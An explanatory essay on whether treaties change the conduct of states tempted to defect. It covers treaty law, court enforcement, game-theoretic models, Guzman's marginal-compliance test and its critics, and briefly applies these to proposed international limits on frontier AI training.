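# Whether international agreements change the conduct of states that have reasons to defect

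## What a treaty can and cannot do without an enforcer

International agreements are promises between governments on matters ranging from postal rates and air traffic to fishing, trade, pollution and nuclear weapons. No world government enforces them, so scholars of law and politics have long disputed how far they change what states do, especially when a state would gain by breaking its word.

Treaties are the agreements with full legal force. Diplomats settled the basic rules for them in Vienna in 1969, in a treaty that took effect in 1980. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980) is its official British text. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title, so pacts, protocols and conventions can all be treaties.

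### Joining and leaving

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Usually a representative signs the text, and the state later ratifies it, often after a vote in the national parliament, by formally telling the other parties that it consents. Some treaties require only a signature, and others let states join later by accession, a single step with the same effect as ratification. A state that has signed but not yet ratified only has to avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends if it makes clear that it will not join.

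A state can also join a treaty in part by attaching a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some provisions as they apply to that state. It may not do this if the treaty does not allow the reservation or if the reservation would conflict with the treaty's purpose.

Formal rules limit how a state may leave a treaty. Many treaties contain an exit clause, and a party that follows it leaves lawfully. The parties can also end a treaty at any time if they all agree. If a treaty has no exit clause, then under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a party may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. Even then, the party must give twelve months' notice. A state may also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential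 basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. A state cannot use this plea against a treaty that fixes a boundary, or if its own breach caused the change.

Article 60 sets out how states may respond when another party commits a material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the other party may suspend or end the treaty. If there are more parties, the rest can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A party especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender, and if the breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, each can suspend its own performance. Protections for people in humanitarian treaties are exempt, so a state may not abuse prisoners because its enemy does. Article 60 lets injured states suspend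 or end their own obligations, but it gives them no way to make the offender comply.

### Commitments short of a treaty

Governments also put commitments in writing without meaning them to be law. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, is now trying to clarify how to tell such texts from treaties. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) reports that the Commission's drafting committee defines a non-binding agreement as one that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The committee's test is what the participants intended. A clause stating that the text is not binding will normally settle the question, unless the rest of the document contradicts it. Without such a clause, the committee would have lawyers weigh all the indications together, and the label "memorandum of understanding"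 proves little by itself.

The standard example of a non-binding text is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe. A US federal regulation cites it as a document that may have political or moral weight but is not legally an international agreement. The United States told the Commission that it routinely uses non-binding texts because they are flexible and need little procedure. The president can conclude one without the approval of Congress. American drafters leave out the words "shall" and "agree" and any provision on "entry into force" so that nobody mistakes these texts for treaties. The US government objects even to the phrase "non-binding agreement", but the Commission's drafting committee has kept it.

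Non-binding international agreements create no new legal obligations but may still carry "significant moral and political incentives for compliance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*. A treaty adds a legal duty to those incentives. It is less clear how much that duty changes what states do, because usually no one has the power to make them comply.

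### Courts without a police force

A national court can summon an unwilling defendant, but an international court can hear a dispute between states only if all of them have consented. The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (2023) describes this as a major difference between the two kinds of law. States may consent to a hearing on one dispute or accept a court's authority in advance. The United Nations Treaty Collection lists the states that have accepted the "compulsory" jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague. The list puts brackets around states whose acceptances have expired or otherwise ended, including Bolivia, Brazil, Colombia and El Salvador.

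Article 94 of the Charter of the United Nations obliges every member to comply with the Court's judgment in any case to which it is a party. If the losing state refuses, the winner can turn to the Security Council, which may act "if it deems necessary" but has never used that power to enforce a judgment (Harvard Law School, 2024). Each of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) can veto its decisions. Nicaragua turned to the Council after winning a judgment in 1986 over American support for the Contra rebels (UN News, 2024), but the United States vetoed the resolution that called for compliance.

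Russia's conduct in 2022 is a more recent example. Two days after the invasion, Ukraine asked the Court for an urgent order to halt the military operations, as Garay, Hathaway and Zhang recount in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (2026). The Court issued provisional measures, which are temporary orders that protect the parties' rights until a final judgment, but Russia kept fighting.

These are the bad cases, and UN News reports that states comply with the Court's rulings most of the time. But Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, a review of the research, warned that rulings are probably a biased sample, since the governments likely to submit to a third party's decision are the ones already willing to make concessions. Their compliance is weak evidence of how a great power that would never have gone to court would behave.

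### Four situations

If nobody can compel a state to keep an agreement, much depends on whether it wants to break it. A state's payoff is what it gains or loses from an outcome, counting everything its government cares about, such as money, security, standing abroad and votes at home. An incentive is a difference in payoffs that favours one choice over another. A state defects when it does what an agreement forbids, or fails to do what it requires, because doing so has a higher payoff. A poor country that misses a target because it lacks trained inspectors has failed to comply but has not defected.

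Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose, and four of their situations cover most of the ground.

Suppose two neighbouring countries promise each other to vaccinate their cattle against foot-and-mouth disease. They have a common interest, because each would vaccinate to save its own herds even without a written promise.

A railway that crosses a border is a coordination game. Each country wants its track to match the other's width. They may argue hard over whose width to adopt, but once the tracks match, neither gains by tearing up its own. An agreement helps by settling which width to build, and after that it needs little policing.

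In an assurance game, each state prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too, but will defect if it fears the other will. For example, two states may each keep their troops well back from a shared border. Neither wants the other's land, and both prefer the calm and the savings. But if one comes to expect the other to move its army up to the border, it will move its own up first.

Fishing in shared waters is often a prisoner's dilemma. Each country earns more this season by taking extra fish, whatever the other does. If both take extra, the stock collapses and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Trust alone does not help here, because a country certain of its neighbour's restraint would still profit by cheating.

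The class a case belongs to depends on what the governments want, and the treaty's subject matter is a poor guide to that. If one of the two neighbours secretly wants the other's land, the quiet frontier is no longer an assurance game. Governments have reasons to hide such wishes and often misjudge one another's, so informed people can disagree about whether anyone has a reason to break a given treaty.

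### Henkin's observation

The American legal scholar Louis Henkin observed that nearly all states keep nearly all their international obligations nearly all the time. D'Amato writes that if any sentence about international law has stood the test of time, it is this one, and asks why it should be true. Even Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist (realists explain world politics by power and interest), accepted that states had scrupulously observed international law in most instances over four centuries. According to Simmons, he attributed this to interests that happened to converge or to the prevailing relations of power. The French thinker Raymond Aron objected to the evidence, writing that "one does not judge international law by peaceful periods and secondary problems".

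States can comply perfectly with a treaty whether or not it changes what they do. If a fishing treaty sets a quota well below what the fleets could profitably catch, and every party stays within it, the treaty is probably restraining at least one of them. Compliance would also be perfect if the quota were too high for any fleet to reach, but the treaty would then have no effect. The rules on joining make this second kind of treaty easy to produce, because states write their own obligations, can enter reservations to provisions they find inconvenient, and need not join at all.

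The word "nearly" is also a problem because, as Simmons points out, nobody knows what the denominator of a compliance rate would be. On any given day, a state passes up countless chances to break its treaties, and most of those chances never tempted it. Researchers who look at the same behaviour can therefore disagree completely about how far law governs foreign policy. Henkin's sentence is probably correct, but it is an informed impression and not based on a count.

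Four positions dominate the debate over treaty compliance. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the founders of the managerial school, hold that states feel a real obligation to keep their treaties, and that negotiation and positive incentives improve compliance more than punishment does. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, of the enforcement school, answer that states mostly comply where a treaty demands little change in behaviour, and that agreements which demand more will need some form of enforcement. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner are sceptics, whom Thompson groups with the realists in *The rational enforcement of international law* (2009). They argue that law has no independent effect, and that states comply when they lose nothing by it or when powerful states press them to. Andrew Guzman also assumes that states are selfish, but argues in *How International Law Works*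 (2008) that law can change their conduct, though only by changing what they stand to gain or lose. In his view, an agreement matters only as far as it produces compliance that would not otherwise have occurred.

### Why AI is a hard case

Some proposals would now have states make an unusually demanding promise to limit the training of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A developer produces such a model in a training run, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on a vast body of data. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication.

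A limit on AI training would face most of the difficulties above. It would have to bind the United States and China, each of which can veto any Security Council attempt to enforce a judgment against it. It would forbid training that both may badly want to do, since a lead in AI could bring wealth and military strength. The remedy in Article 60, release from one's own promise, would do little for a state that learns of a rival's secret training run only after the rival has pulled ahead.

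It is also unclear which of the four situations the two governments would be in. If both believed an uncontrolled model would be a disaster for whoever built it, they would be in something like an assurance game, and good information about each other might be enough to hold them to a limit. If either believed the lead was worth the risk, it would have reason to cheat whether or not the other complied. Henkin's observation is not much help in determining which case applies, because it averages over treaties of every kind, many of which were easy to keep.

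## Compliance and effect: the marginal-compliance test

In *How International Law Works*, Guzman distinguishes easy promises from demanding ones by asking what each party would have done without the agreement. Some parties would have done what it requires anyway, and some violate it regardless. Guzman counts only the rest, who comply because of the agreement, toward its effect. He calls their contribution a "marginal increase in compliance", so the criterion can be called the marginal-compliance test.

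The argument for it has five steps:

1. Governments make agreements in order to change what states do.
2. A state's conduct can match an agreement for reasons that have nothing to do with the agreement.
3. A party that would have complied anyway does nothing different because of the agreement, and neither does a party that violates it regardless.
4. An agreement therefore makes a difference only through the parties that comply because of it.
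5. A compliance rate also includes the parties that would have complied anyway, so a high rate does not show that the agreement made a difference.

It is easy to find cases where states complied with a treaty for reasons unrelated to it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the example of the whaling treaties, whose total quotas for most of their history roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, though evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. When the Soviet economy collapsed, pollution fell along with output, so the successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties without doing anything to implement them. Raustiala expected violations to start once those economies recovered.

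An agreement's effectiveness is how much it changes states' conduct, compared with what they would have done without it. Social scientists call that alternative the counterfactual.

Guzman's test is easier to pass than the standard some sceptics set. Goldsmith and Posner discount cases where a state complied out of self-interest. Howse and Teitel, in *Beyond Compliance*, find it curious to demand that a legal system routinely make its subjects act against their own interests. Guzman's test does not require this, so a state that complies only to protect its reputation counts in full, provided the agreement is what put its reputation at stake.

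### Depth and the school orchestra

States choose which promises to make, and *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses a story about school music to explain how this affects the evidence. A school board member suspects that rehearsals are a waste of money. Her district has cut them by 75 percent, while a rival district has kept its music budget. She attends fifteen concerts in each district, counts the mistakes and finds few in either, so she concludes that rehearsals do not make orchestras better. But conductors in her district may have avoided embarrassment by choosing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky. If so, the number of mistakes does not measure the harm the cuts did.

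In the analogy, mistakes stand for violations and rehearsal time stands for enforcement. Governments can choose among countless possible treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break. High compliance with weak enforcement could mean that states will keep any agreement without enforcement, or that they sign only the agreements that need little of it. The story is invented and cannot settle which is true, but it shows that a high compliance rate is consistent with both.

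Agreements on North Sea pollution provide some evidence that governments choose easier commitments when failing to meet them would break the law. The surrounding states made both binding and non-binding commitments. According to Raustiala, the non-binding ones were far more ambitious, with clear percentage cuts for major pollutants, and they proved fairly effective. Some later became binding. Raustiala concedes that the evidence on non-binding commitments is not robust, but the pattern is consistent with governments avoiding legal duties that they might fail to meet.

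Downs and colleagues use the term "depth" for how demanding a treaty is. Ideally, depth would be the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation in a policy area that a treaty captures. Since nobody knows what a perfect treaty would achieve, they instead define it as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth concerns what a treaty requires, not what it achieves, so a deep treaty is ineffective if every state ignores it. Downs and colleagues then use a model of tariff cuts to argue that deeper treaties need heavier punishments to sustain them.

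Estimating a treaty's depth requires estimating what the state would have done without it. Where no theory gives a reliable estimate, Downs and colleagues suggest using either the status quo at signing or a projection of the earlier trend. The choice can determine whether a treaty appears to have any depth at all. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant, its emissions have been falling by 3 units a year, and a treaty requires it to reach 85 in five years. The depth is 15 units measured from the status quo, but zero measured from the trend. If emissions had instead been rising by 3 units a year and the treaty froze them at 100, the depth after five years would be zero measured from the status quo and 15 measured from the trend.

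Negotiators know that the choice of baseline affects how much a state must change. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, points out that the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, measured emissions cuts from 1990. Russia had already made huge reductions by the time it ratified, because its emissions had fallen with the Soviet economy. In talks on an acid rain treaty, the United States argued for a standard based on the best available technology, much of which it had already installed.

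### A loose limit and a strict one

A treaty can have a higher compliance rate than another yet change the conduct of fewer states. In a hypothetical case, ten states share an inland sea and are considering a limit on the phosphorus that each may discharge into it. Under a loose limit, seven would comply anyway, two would comply because of the treaty and one would violate it. Under a strict limit, two would comply anyway, four would comply because of the treaty and four would violate it.

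| | Loose limit | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Comply anyway | 7 | 2 |
| Comply because of the treaty | 2 | 4 |
| Violate | 1 | 4 |
| Compliance with the treaty | 90% | 60% |
| Compliance without the treaty | 70% | 20% |
| Effect | 20 points | 40 points |

A treaty's effect is the compliance rate minus what the rate would have been without the treaty. An official who looked only at compliance would choose a loose limit with high compliance over a strict one with lower compliance, even if the strict one changed the conduct of twice as many states. But a limit can also be too strict to have much effect. If no state would meet it without the treaty, and only one in ten would change its conduct to comply, compliance would be 10 percent and the effect 10 percentage points.

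### Hard cases

The table counts the four violators of the strict limit as failures, which may understate the treaty's effect. Suppose the limit is 50 tonnes a year. The four states that comply because of the treaty have each come down from 70 tonnes to 50, a total reduction of 80 tonnes. The four violators have each come down from 100 tonnes to 60, because the treaty shamed them into building some treatment plants, a total reduction of 160 tonnes. Under Guzman's test the violators contribute nothing, yet they account for two thirds of the overall reduction.

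Meyer argues that much of international law may combine low compliance with high effectiveness. Many environmental treaties penalise deliberate violations but offer help to states that try and fall short. A government can therefore reduce its penalty by making an effort, even if it never reaches the standard. Los Angeles is a well-measured domestic parallel. In the late 1980s, ozone there could exceed the federal limit on 180 days a year, and by 1999 the estimate was under sixty. The city was still in violation, but Raustiala thinks few people would deny the Clean Air Act some of the credit.

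So the third step of the argument is too strong, since a party can violate an agreement and still behave differently because of it. The remedy is to count the whole change in conduct, whether or not the party ends up complying. This keeps Guzman's central idea and drops only the assumption that compliance is all that matters. Compliance is nearly all that matters for some promises, such as a promise not to invade a neighbour, where a state earns little credit for invading with half the army it had planned to use.

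Timing causes a different problem, because some states change their conduct before they join. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, governments promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, and many accept the article only when they are ready to comply. Raustiala describes the rule as a goal they work towards, perhaps to impress investors. Putnam (2020), in *Resurrecting Compliance in Assessing Law's Impact on Behavior*, notes that states may improve their conduct before joining bodies with entry requirements, such as the European Union. States about to sign an armistice often do the reverse and seize as much territory as they can.

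Comparing conduct before and after signature would miss the candidate's reforms and overstate the armistice's effect. The proper comparison is with what states would have done if there had been no treaty to join. The two baselines that Downs and colleagues suggest, the status quo at signing and the earlier trend, can both mislead in the candidate's case because they would already include the reforms.

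A treaty can also work by preventing a change in conduct. Meyer cites the argument that new democracies join human rights treaties to put pressure on later governments that may not share their views. Conduct doesn't change at ratification, or later if the successor gives in to the pressure. The treaty has still had an effect if that successor would otherwise have jailed its critics. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, describes the general problem as one of preferences that shift over time, so that a state later has reason to break a promise that was worth making. Guzman's test covers this case, since the later government complies only because of the agreement. But a researcher who looks too early will classify the state as one that would have complied anyway.

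The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. Raustiala writes that it obliges many states to go on doing what they already do, so the causal link between the treaty and their compliance is very weak. That may be right about a state on the day it joined, but it may underestimate the treaty's later effect, because the promise lasts for decades and one of those states may someday have a government that wants a bomb.

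A treaty's effect can also be attributed to another cause. Goldsmith and Posner credit democracy, peace and economic development with improving human rights, and doubt that ratifying treaties does the same. Howse and Teitel reply that if treaties help a new democracy survive, then some of the improvement credited to democracy is due to the treaties. Something similar may have happened with acid rain. Germany learned from a European monitoring programme that acid rain was harming it too, and then favoured stricter rules. A later observer would have seen a government that wanted to cut emissions for its own reasons. The programme was part of the acid rain treaty by then, but it predated the treaty, so Germany might have learned of the harm anyway.

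Treaties can also change what non-members do. On a strict reading of Guzman's test, this does not count, because a state cannot comply with an agreement it has not joined. Simmons warns that studies of ratification's effects may underestimate a treaty's influence, since states that never ratified may adopt its norms too. If members of a fishing treaty each cut their catch by 30 tonnes and non-members follow their example by cutting 10, the difference between the groups is only 20 tonnes.

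Comparing members with non-members can also overstate an agreement's effect. If five members each cut their catch by 30 tonnes, and five non-members each catch 20 tonnes more because more fish are left in the water, the difference between the two groups' changes is 50 tonnes per state. But the average catch across all ten states has fallen by only 5 tonnes. An estimate of the effect on fish stocks should therefore include non-members.

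### Objections to the test

Kingsbury (1998), in *The Concept of Compliance as a Function of Competing Conceptions*, objects that researchers usually take "compliance" to mean that behaviour corresponds to a rule, which presupposes that law is a body of rules. Kingsbury argues that the word has no meaning without a prior theory of law, and that its meaning varies between theories. Meyer, for example, sees international law as a continuing negotiation, in which a state that departs from the usual reading of a rule may be proposing a new reading. Classifying that state simply as a violator assumes a different theory of law.

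Meyer also gives the best reply, which is that an observer can judge effectiveness by whether the law changed the state's behaviour, regardless of what the rule says. In the case of the inland sea, one could compare the phosphorus with and without the treaty and never read the text. Kingsbury's objection still applies to the compliance rate, but it mostly doesn't apply to the question of effect. It still applies in part because the observer needed a reason to measure phosphorus and to count less of it as progress.

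Putnam accepts that compliance is a poor guide to whether law has changed anything, but thinks that scholars who want to drop the concept have overcorrected. Putnam compares describing law's influence without it to describing a rainstorm without the concepts of wet and dry. The line between legal and illegal conduct is also less fixed than most studies assume. Treaties use general language that people must apply to particular cases, so two readers acting in good faith can draw the line in different places. States also react to the line itself, and a government that learns it is doing far more than the minimum may decide to do less.

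Researchers can answer much of this objection by measuring conduct directly, for example in tonnes of phosphorus, and then assessing compliance under each plausible reading of the rule. If the ten states disagree about whether their limit covers farm runoff, compliance may be 60 percent on one reading and 30 percent on the other, but the same amount of phosphorus reaches the sea either way. This approach works less well for a duty to give foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment", because that conduct has no physical unit and a researcher must decide what is fair before counting anything. For rules of that kind, Putnam is right that nobody can study the effect without first taking a position on compliance.

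Howse and Teitel go further and argue that even a change in state conduct that serves a rule's purpose is too narrow a test of why international law matters. They call Guzman perhaps the most extreme of the scholars who put compliance at the centre. One of their examples is a long trade dispute over Canadian softwood lumber, which Canada settled partly because it doubted that the United States would comply with further rulings. They argue that the terms would make little sense if Canada had expected full compliance, but that without any rules it would be hard to explain why the far stronger United States settled at all. In another example, the Soviet bloc accepted the human rights norms of the Helsinki Final Act and hardly complied with them, but dissidents organised around the broken promises, which arguably hastened the end of communism.

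These are good examples, but most of them are changes in conduct that would not have happened without the agreement. A measure of effect can include them if it covers more than the text of the rule and the governments that signed it. Howse and Teitel also quote the political scientist John Ruggie, who held that norms do not cause behaviour the way a bullet through the heart causes death. He may be right, but the claim that the Helsinki Final Act hastened the fall of communism is still causal, and it is much harder to establish than a claim about phosphorus.

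Guzman's question is not the only one worth asking about international law, and that much of the objection stands. But some governments badly need his question answered. A state that is about to destroy its missiles because a rival has promised to do the same wants to know whether the promise will change what the rival does. The agreement's influence on legal argument or on the rival's dissidents will not reassure it. Howse and Teitel accept that compliance is especially important in peace and disarmament treaties, where one side may disarm while the other secretly arms, but they complain that researchers have given at least as much attention to human rights treaties, which do not pose this danger.

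### Whether anyone can observe the effect

Even if effect is what matters, it may not be observable. The table shows which of the ten states would have complied anyway, but a real observer does not have that information. Under the loose limit, the observer sees nine states comply and one violate. The effect could be anywhere from zero, if all nine would have complied anyway, to 90 points, if none would have. For the strict limit, the range is zero to 60 points. Compliance records alone therefore cannot show which treaty had the larger effect.

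More data will not necessarily help isolate a treaty's effect. Simmons explains that states write treaties for a purpose, so it is hard to know whether the treaty or that purpose drives what they do. States also choose whether to ratify, so those that do are not a random sample. Simmons calls the statistical methods for dealing with these problems highly imperfect.

These problems are a reason to distrust confident verdicts from either side. A sceptic who fails to detect an effect has not shown that there is none. But even when effects are hard to measure, compliance rates are a poor substitute, just as the number of patients who finish a bottle of medicine is a poor substitute for the number it cured.

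A change in the law occasionally comes close to an experiment. In the 1990s Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. As Raustiala recounts, most residents drove much as before, but in the first months the share of motorists going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent. The old limit had apparently made a large difference to only a few drivers. Even this evidence is imperfect, because most of the fast drivers came from other states, and some may have come because they could drive fast there. The nearest equivalent for a treaty is what a state does after it withdraws. That evidence is more biased, because a state that withdraws has often already decided to do something the treaty forbids.

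## Agreements that record what states already want

Guzman argues in *How International Law Works* that law has little effect on conduct where states' interests already agree, since the parties would do what the agreement requires anyway.

One of his examples is a promise between Canada and the United States not to attack each other. Neither government wants a war with the other, so both would stay at peace with or without the promise. Their compliance therefore wouldn't show that the promise had changed their conduct. In such cases of common interest, each party's best choice for itself is also what the other party wants it to do.

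Some promises are harder to keep than others, even between countries with good relations. The Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909 limits how far the United States and Canada may obstruct or divert water that would flow across their border. Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, a review of a book by Goldsmith and Posner, points out that each country still has some incentive to divert the water.

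Guzman's other examples are coordination games, including standards for air travel, rail gauges and the choice of a host for the Olympic Games. In pure coordination, the parties don't care which option they choose as long as they all choose the same one. Often, though, they do care, as when several want to host the same Games.

A bitter quarrel over terms need not lead to cheating later. Suppose two countries gain nothing from a railway unless their tracks match. If they do match, the country whose track width is adopted gains 5, and the country that has to rebuild gains 3. The second country may resent the outcome, but going back to its old width would reduce its gain from 3 to zero.

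An agreement that states have no reason to break needs little enforcement, but it can still change what they do. If two countries each chose at random between two railway track widths, they would match only half the time. An agreement that made them match every time would have an effect of 50 percentage points, even though neither country was ever tempted to cheat. In practice, the second country to build could measure the first one's track and copy it, so a treaty's effect includes only the matching that such simpler methods would not have produced.

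### What Guzman concedes

Guzman accepts that states may have reasons to want a formal agreement even when their interests seem to align. Their payoffs may change, so that a promise nobody wants to break today becomes tempting to break later. They may also be unsure of each other's payoffs. Canada and the United States have had a long time to learn that neither wants to attack the other, but two states with a worse history may both want peace without either knowing that the other does.

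These concessions apply to many real treaties, because governments often make promises meant to outlast their time in office and seldom know exactly what a rival wants. Fewer agreements therefore merely record shared preferences than the oxygen example suggests, and an outsider may struggle to tell which ones do.

### Restraint that depends on trust

The assurance game is a harder test of the claim, because the states want the same outcome. Two rivals each decide whether to build a new weapon. The table gives one rival's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

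| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 6 |

Suppose one state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 10*p*, while racing has a certain payoff of 6. The state should hold back only if *p* is above 60 percent.

If each state thinks the other is 50 percent likely to hold back, holding back is worth 5 and racing is worth 6, so both race. If a treaty raises both estimates to 70 percent, holding back is worth 7, so both hold back and each gets 10 instead of 6. Neither has a reason to cheat, because racing against a restrained rival would cut its payoff from 10 to 6. By Guzman's own test, the treaty has the largest possible effect, because it moves both states from racing to holding back.

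Uncertainty about payoffs, which he concedes, explains part of this. A state might put the probability at only 50 percent because it suspects that its rival wants the lead for its own sake. But two states can race even if they know each other's payoffs exactly. If each expects the other to race, racing is the best choice for both, so both will race, as expected. An agreement could stop them from racing without changing what either wants or revealing anything new about it.

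The effect depends on how likely each state already thinks the other is to hold back. Raising that estimate from 20 percent to 50 would change nothing because both states would still race, and raising it from 70 to 95 would change nothing because both were already holding back. The promise between Canada and the United States resembles the second case, since each is already close to certain that the other will hold back.

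A treaty's effect also depends on whether the promise is credible. In the table, a state that plans to race gets 6 whatever its rival does, so it has no motive to lie. Suppose instead that racing against a restrained rival yielded 8. Mutual restraint would still be the best outcome for both, but a state that planned to race would now gain by persuading the other to hold back, so its promise would be weaker evidence of its intentions. Racing would also have a higher expected payoff, 6 + 2*p, so holding back would be the better choice only if *p* were above 75 percent, and a treaty that raised the estimates to 70 percent would fail. If racing against a restrained rival yielded more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice however much a state trusted its rival.

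Clear examples are hard to find because governments do not disclose their payoffs. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer 2010) describes the case of SALT II, a US–Soviet nuclear arms treaty that President Carter signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified. The Reagan administration confirmed in 1982 that it would not seek ratification. Reagan nevertheless announced that the United States would keep to the treaty's rules as long as the Soviet Union did, and both countries followed them for several years. States in an assurance game would behave this way, but so would states in a prisoner's dilemma that feared retaliation, or states that had no plans to exceed the limits.

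### Focal points

A focal point is an option that stands out, so that each party expects the others to choose it. Ginsburg and McAdams, in *Adjudicating in anarchy* (2004), use the idea to explain why states often obey international courts that cannot punish them. For example, Britain obeyed an 1872 tribunal that had no means of enforcement and paid the United States $15.5 million for damage done by the *Alabama*, a ship built in Britain and sold to the Confederacy during the American Civil War.

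Their main model is a coordination game called Hawk/Dove, in which two states claim the same territory. Each wants the other to give way, but a fight is the worst outcome for both. For example, the territory might be an island worth 10 to the state that gets it, while a fight would leave each state with a loss of 20 and a state that gave way would get nothing. If each state thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other will stand firm, pressing its claim has an expected payoff of 2.5, which is better than giving way, so both press their claims and end up fighting.

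States can avoid such fights by following a convention, such as letting the first possessor keep the territory. But conventions are never complete, and two governments may disagree about what counts as possession or who arrived first. A tribunal can help by clarifying what the convention means, which creates a focal point, or by revealing something about the facts. Once it has ruled, the loser expects the winner to rely on the ruling and stand firm, so it has reason to give way even if it thinks the judges were wrong. If it puts the probability that the winner will stand firm at 90 percent, pressing the claim has an expected payoff of −17. *The Expressive Power of Adjudication* (2005) adds that a clarifying ruling can guide those who might later face a similar dispute.

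A treaty that draws a border could work the same way, though Ginsburg and McAdams mainly discuss rulings. They reviewed every case before the International Court of Justice and found strong support for their theory, but Simmons's warning that court rulings are probably a biased sample applies here too. Their model also applies only when the territory is worth little compared with the losses from a war, and they treat the use of force as a limit on what the Court can do.

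In response to this argument, Guzman and Meyer agree that states sometimes make agreements to create focal points, but call this the least significant of their four explanations for non-binding agreements. In a simple coordination game, states will comply no matter how an option is picked out, so the text does not have to be law, and officials may find a non-binding one easier to produce. Their answer assumes that the states are confident the arrangement will keep enforcing itself. If they are not, they may want a binding promise from the start.

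The reply therefore refutes the idea that a treaty changes states' conduct through its legal force, but it doesn't show that the agreement itself has no effect. If two states would have fought over an island and a written agreement on the boundary prevents the fight, the agreement has changed their conduct whether or not it is legally binding.

### Binding later governments

A government may also sign a treaty to restrain its own successors, which political scientists call lock-in. Moravcsik's *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000) tests this explanation on the European Convention on Human Rights, which came into force in 1953. The convention set up a commission and a court to hear complaints against governments, including from their own citizens. Governments almost never bring complaints against each other, so the usual bargain, in which each side restrains itself to get restraint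 from the other, does little to explain why any government would agree to this.

In Moravcsik's account, a government weighs the sovereignty it would lose to an independent court, which may strike down laws it likes, against the chance that the court may one day obstruct a successor that tries to dismantle democracy. This protection is of little benefit to an old and stable democracy, but it may be worth the loss of control for a new one threatened by communists, fascists or its own army.

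If powerful democracies impose human rights treaties on other states, or persuade them to share their ideals, established democracies should lead the campaign for binding rules. If governments instead join to lock in democracy at home, new democracies should lead it, and established ones should prefer declarations and optional clauses. Moravcsik examined the 1949 and 1950 negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights, comparing governments' positions on the court's compulsory jurisdiction and individuals' right to petition. He found that new democracies were the main supporters of binding obligations, and that established democracies sided with dictatorships and transitional regimes in opposing them.

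The pattern is good evidence about motives because the rival theories predict nearly the opposite, but it comes from one negotiation. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, a later study of regional human rights bodies, argues that the design of this and other tests of lock-in prevents firm conclusions, mainly because they examine decisions that do not necessarily give an institution real authority to monitor and publicise antidemocratic behaviour.

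Evidence about why governments created a court also doesn't show that the court restrained anyone. As evidence of restraint, Moravcsik points to a strong record of compliance. Governments have changed laws, reopened trials or paid damages in hundreds of cases, and when the court ruled against the exclusion of gay people from the British armed forces, Britain immediately said it would comply. These cases make it likely that the court changes what elected governments do. They are weaker evidence that it could restrain a government that is abolishing democracy, which was the danger that worried the founders, because such a government may not care how a court in Strasbourg rules. Moravcsik suggests that a ruling could still serve as a warning that prompts opposition at home and perhaps abroad.

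Guzman can accommodate most of this, because he concedes that payoffs may change. The treaty may hardly need to restrain the founding government, but it has to restrain a later one that wants to abuse its citizens.

### Signing as a signal

A signal is an action that reveals something hidden, such as whether a government intends to cooperate. Goldsmith and Posner use signalling to explain why states talk so much about international law if the law has so little effect. According to Guzman's review, they argue that such talk takes almost no effort, so it does not make a state more trusted, but a state that refused to join in would reveal itself as uncooperative. Cooperative and uncooperative states therefore all say the right things, and the talk changes nobody's mind about them. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium.

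Guzman has three objections. First, it is unclear why a state would want to seem cooperative about custom and large treaties if they have no influence on conduct. Second, the talk can be burdensome, because lawsuits can be expensive, especially for poor states, and negotiations can take up a great deal of leaders' time and require political sacrifices. Third, if these burdens grow large enough, some states will stop bearing them and the equilibrium will collapse.

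His last objection is that the theory doesn't connect legal talk to being cooperative. In the economist Michael Spence's original model, education can signal ability to employers because more able workers find it easier to obtain. If legal talk is equally easy for every state, states can't use it to identify cooperative partners any more than they could use the colours of their flags.

Guzman prefers to treat legal commitments as costly signals. A state gains a reputation for cooperation by keeping its promise to comply and damages its reputation by breaking it. A state that expects to break the promise therefore has more to lose by making it, and so has a reason not to sign.

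How strongly a signature suggests that a state will hold back depends on which other states would sign. Imagine 100 possible rivals, of which 50 will hold back and 50 will race. If all 100 would sign a treaty, a signature is no evidence of restraint, and the probability that a signatory will hold back stays at 50 percent. If all 50 of the restrained states would sign but only 21 of the others, the probability rises to about 70 percent. That exceeds the 60 percent threshold in the first assurance game above, so the treaty would change what a state does. It would still do so if 33 of the racers signed, but not if 34 did.

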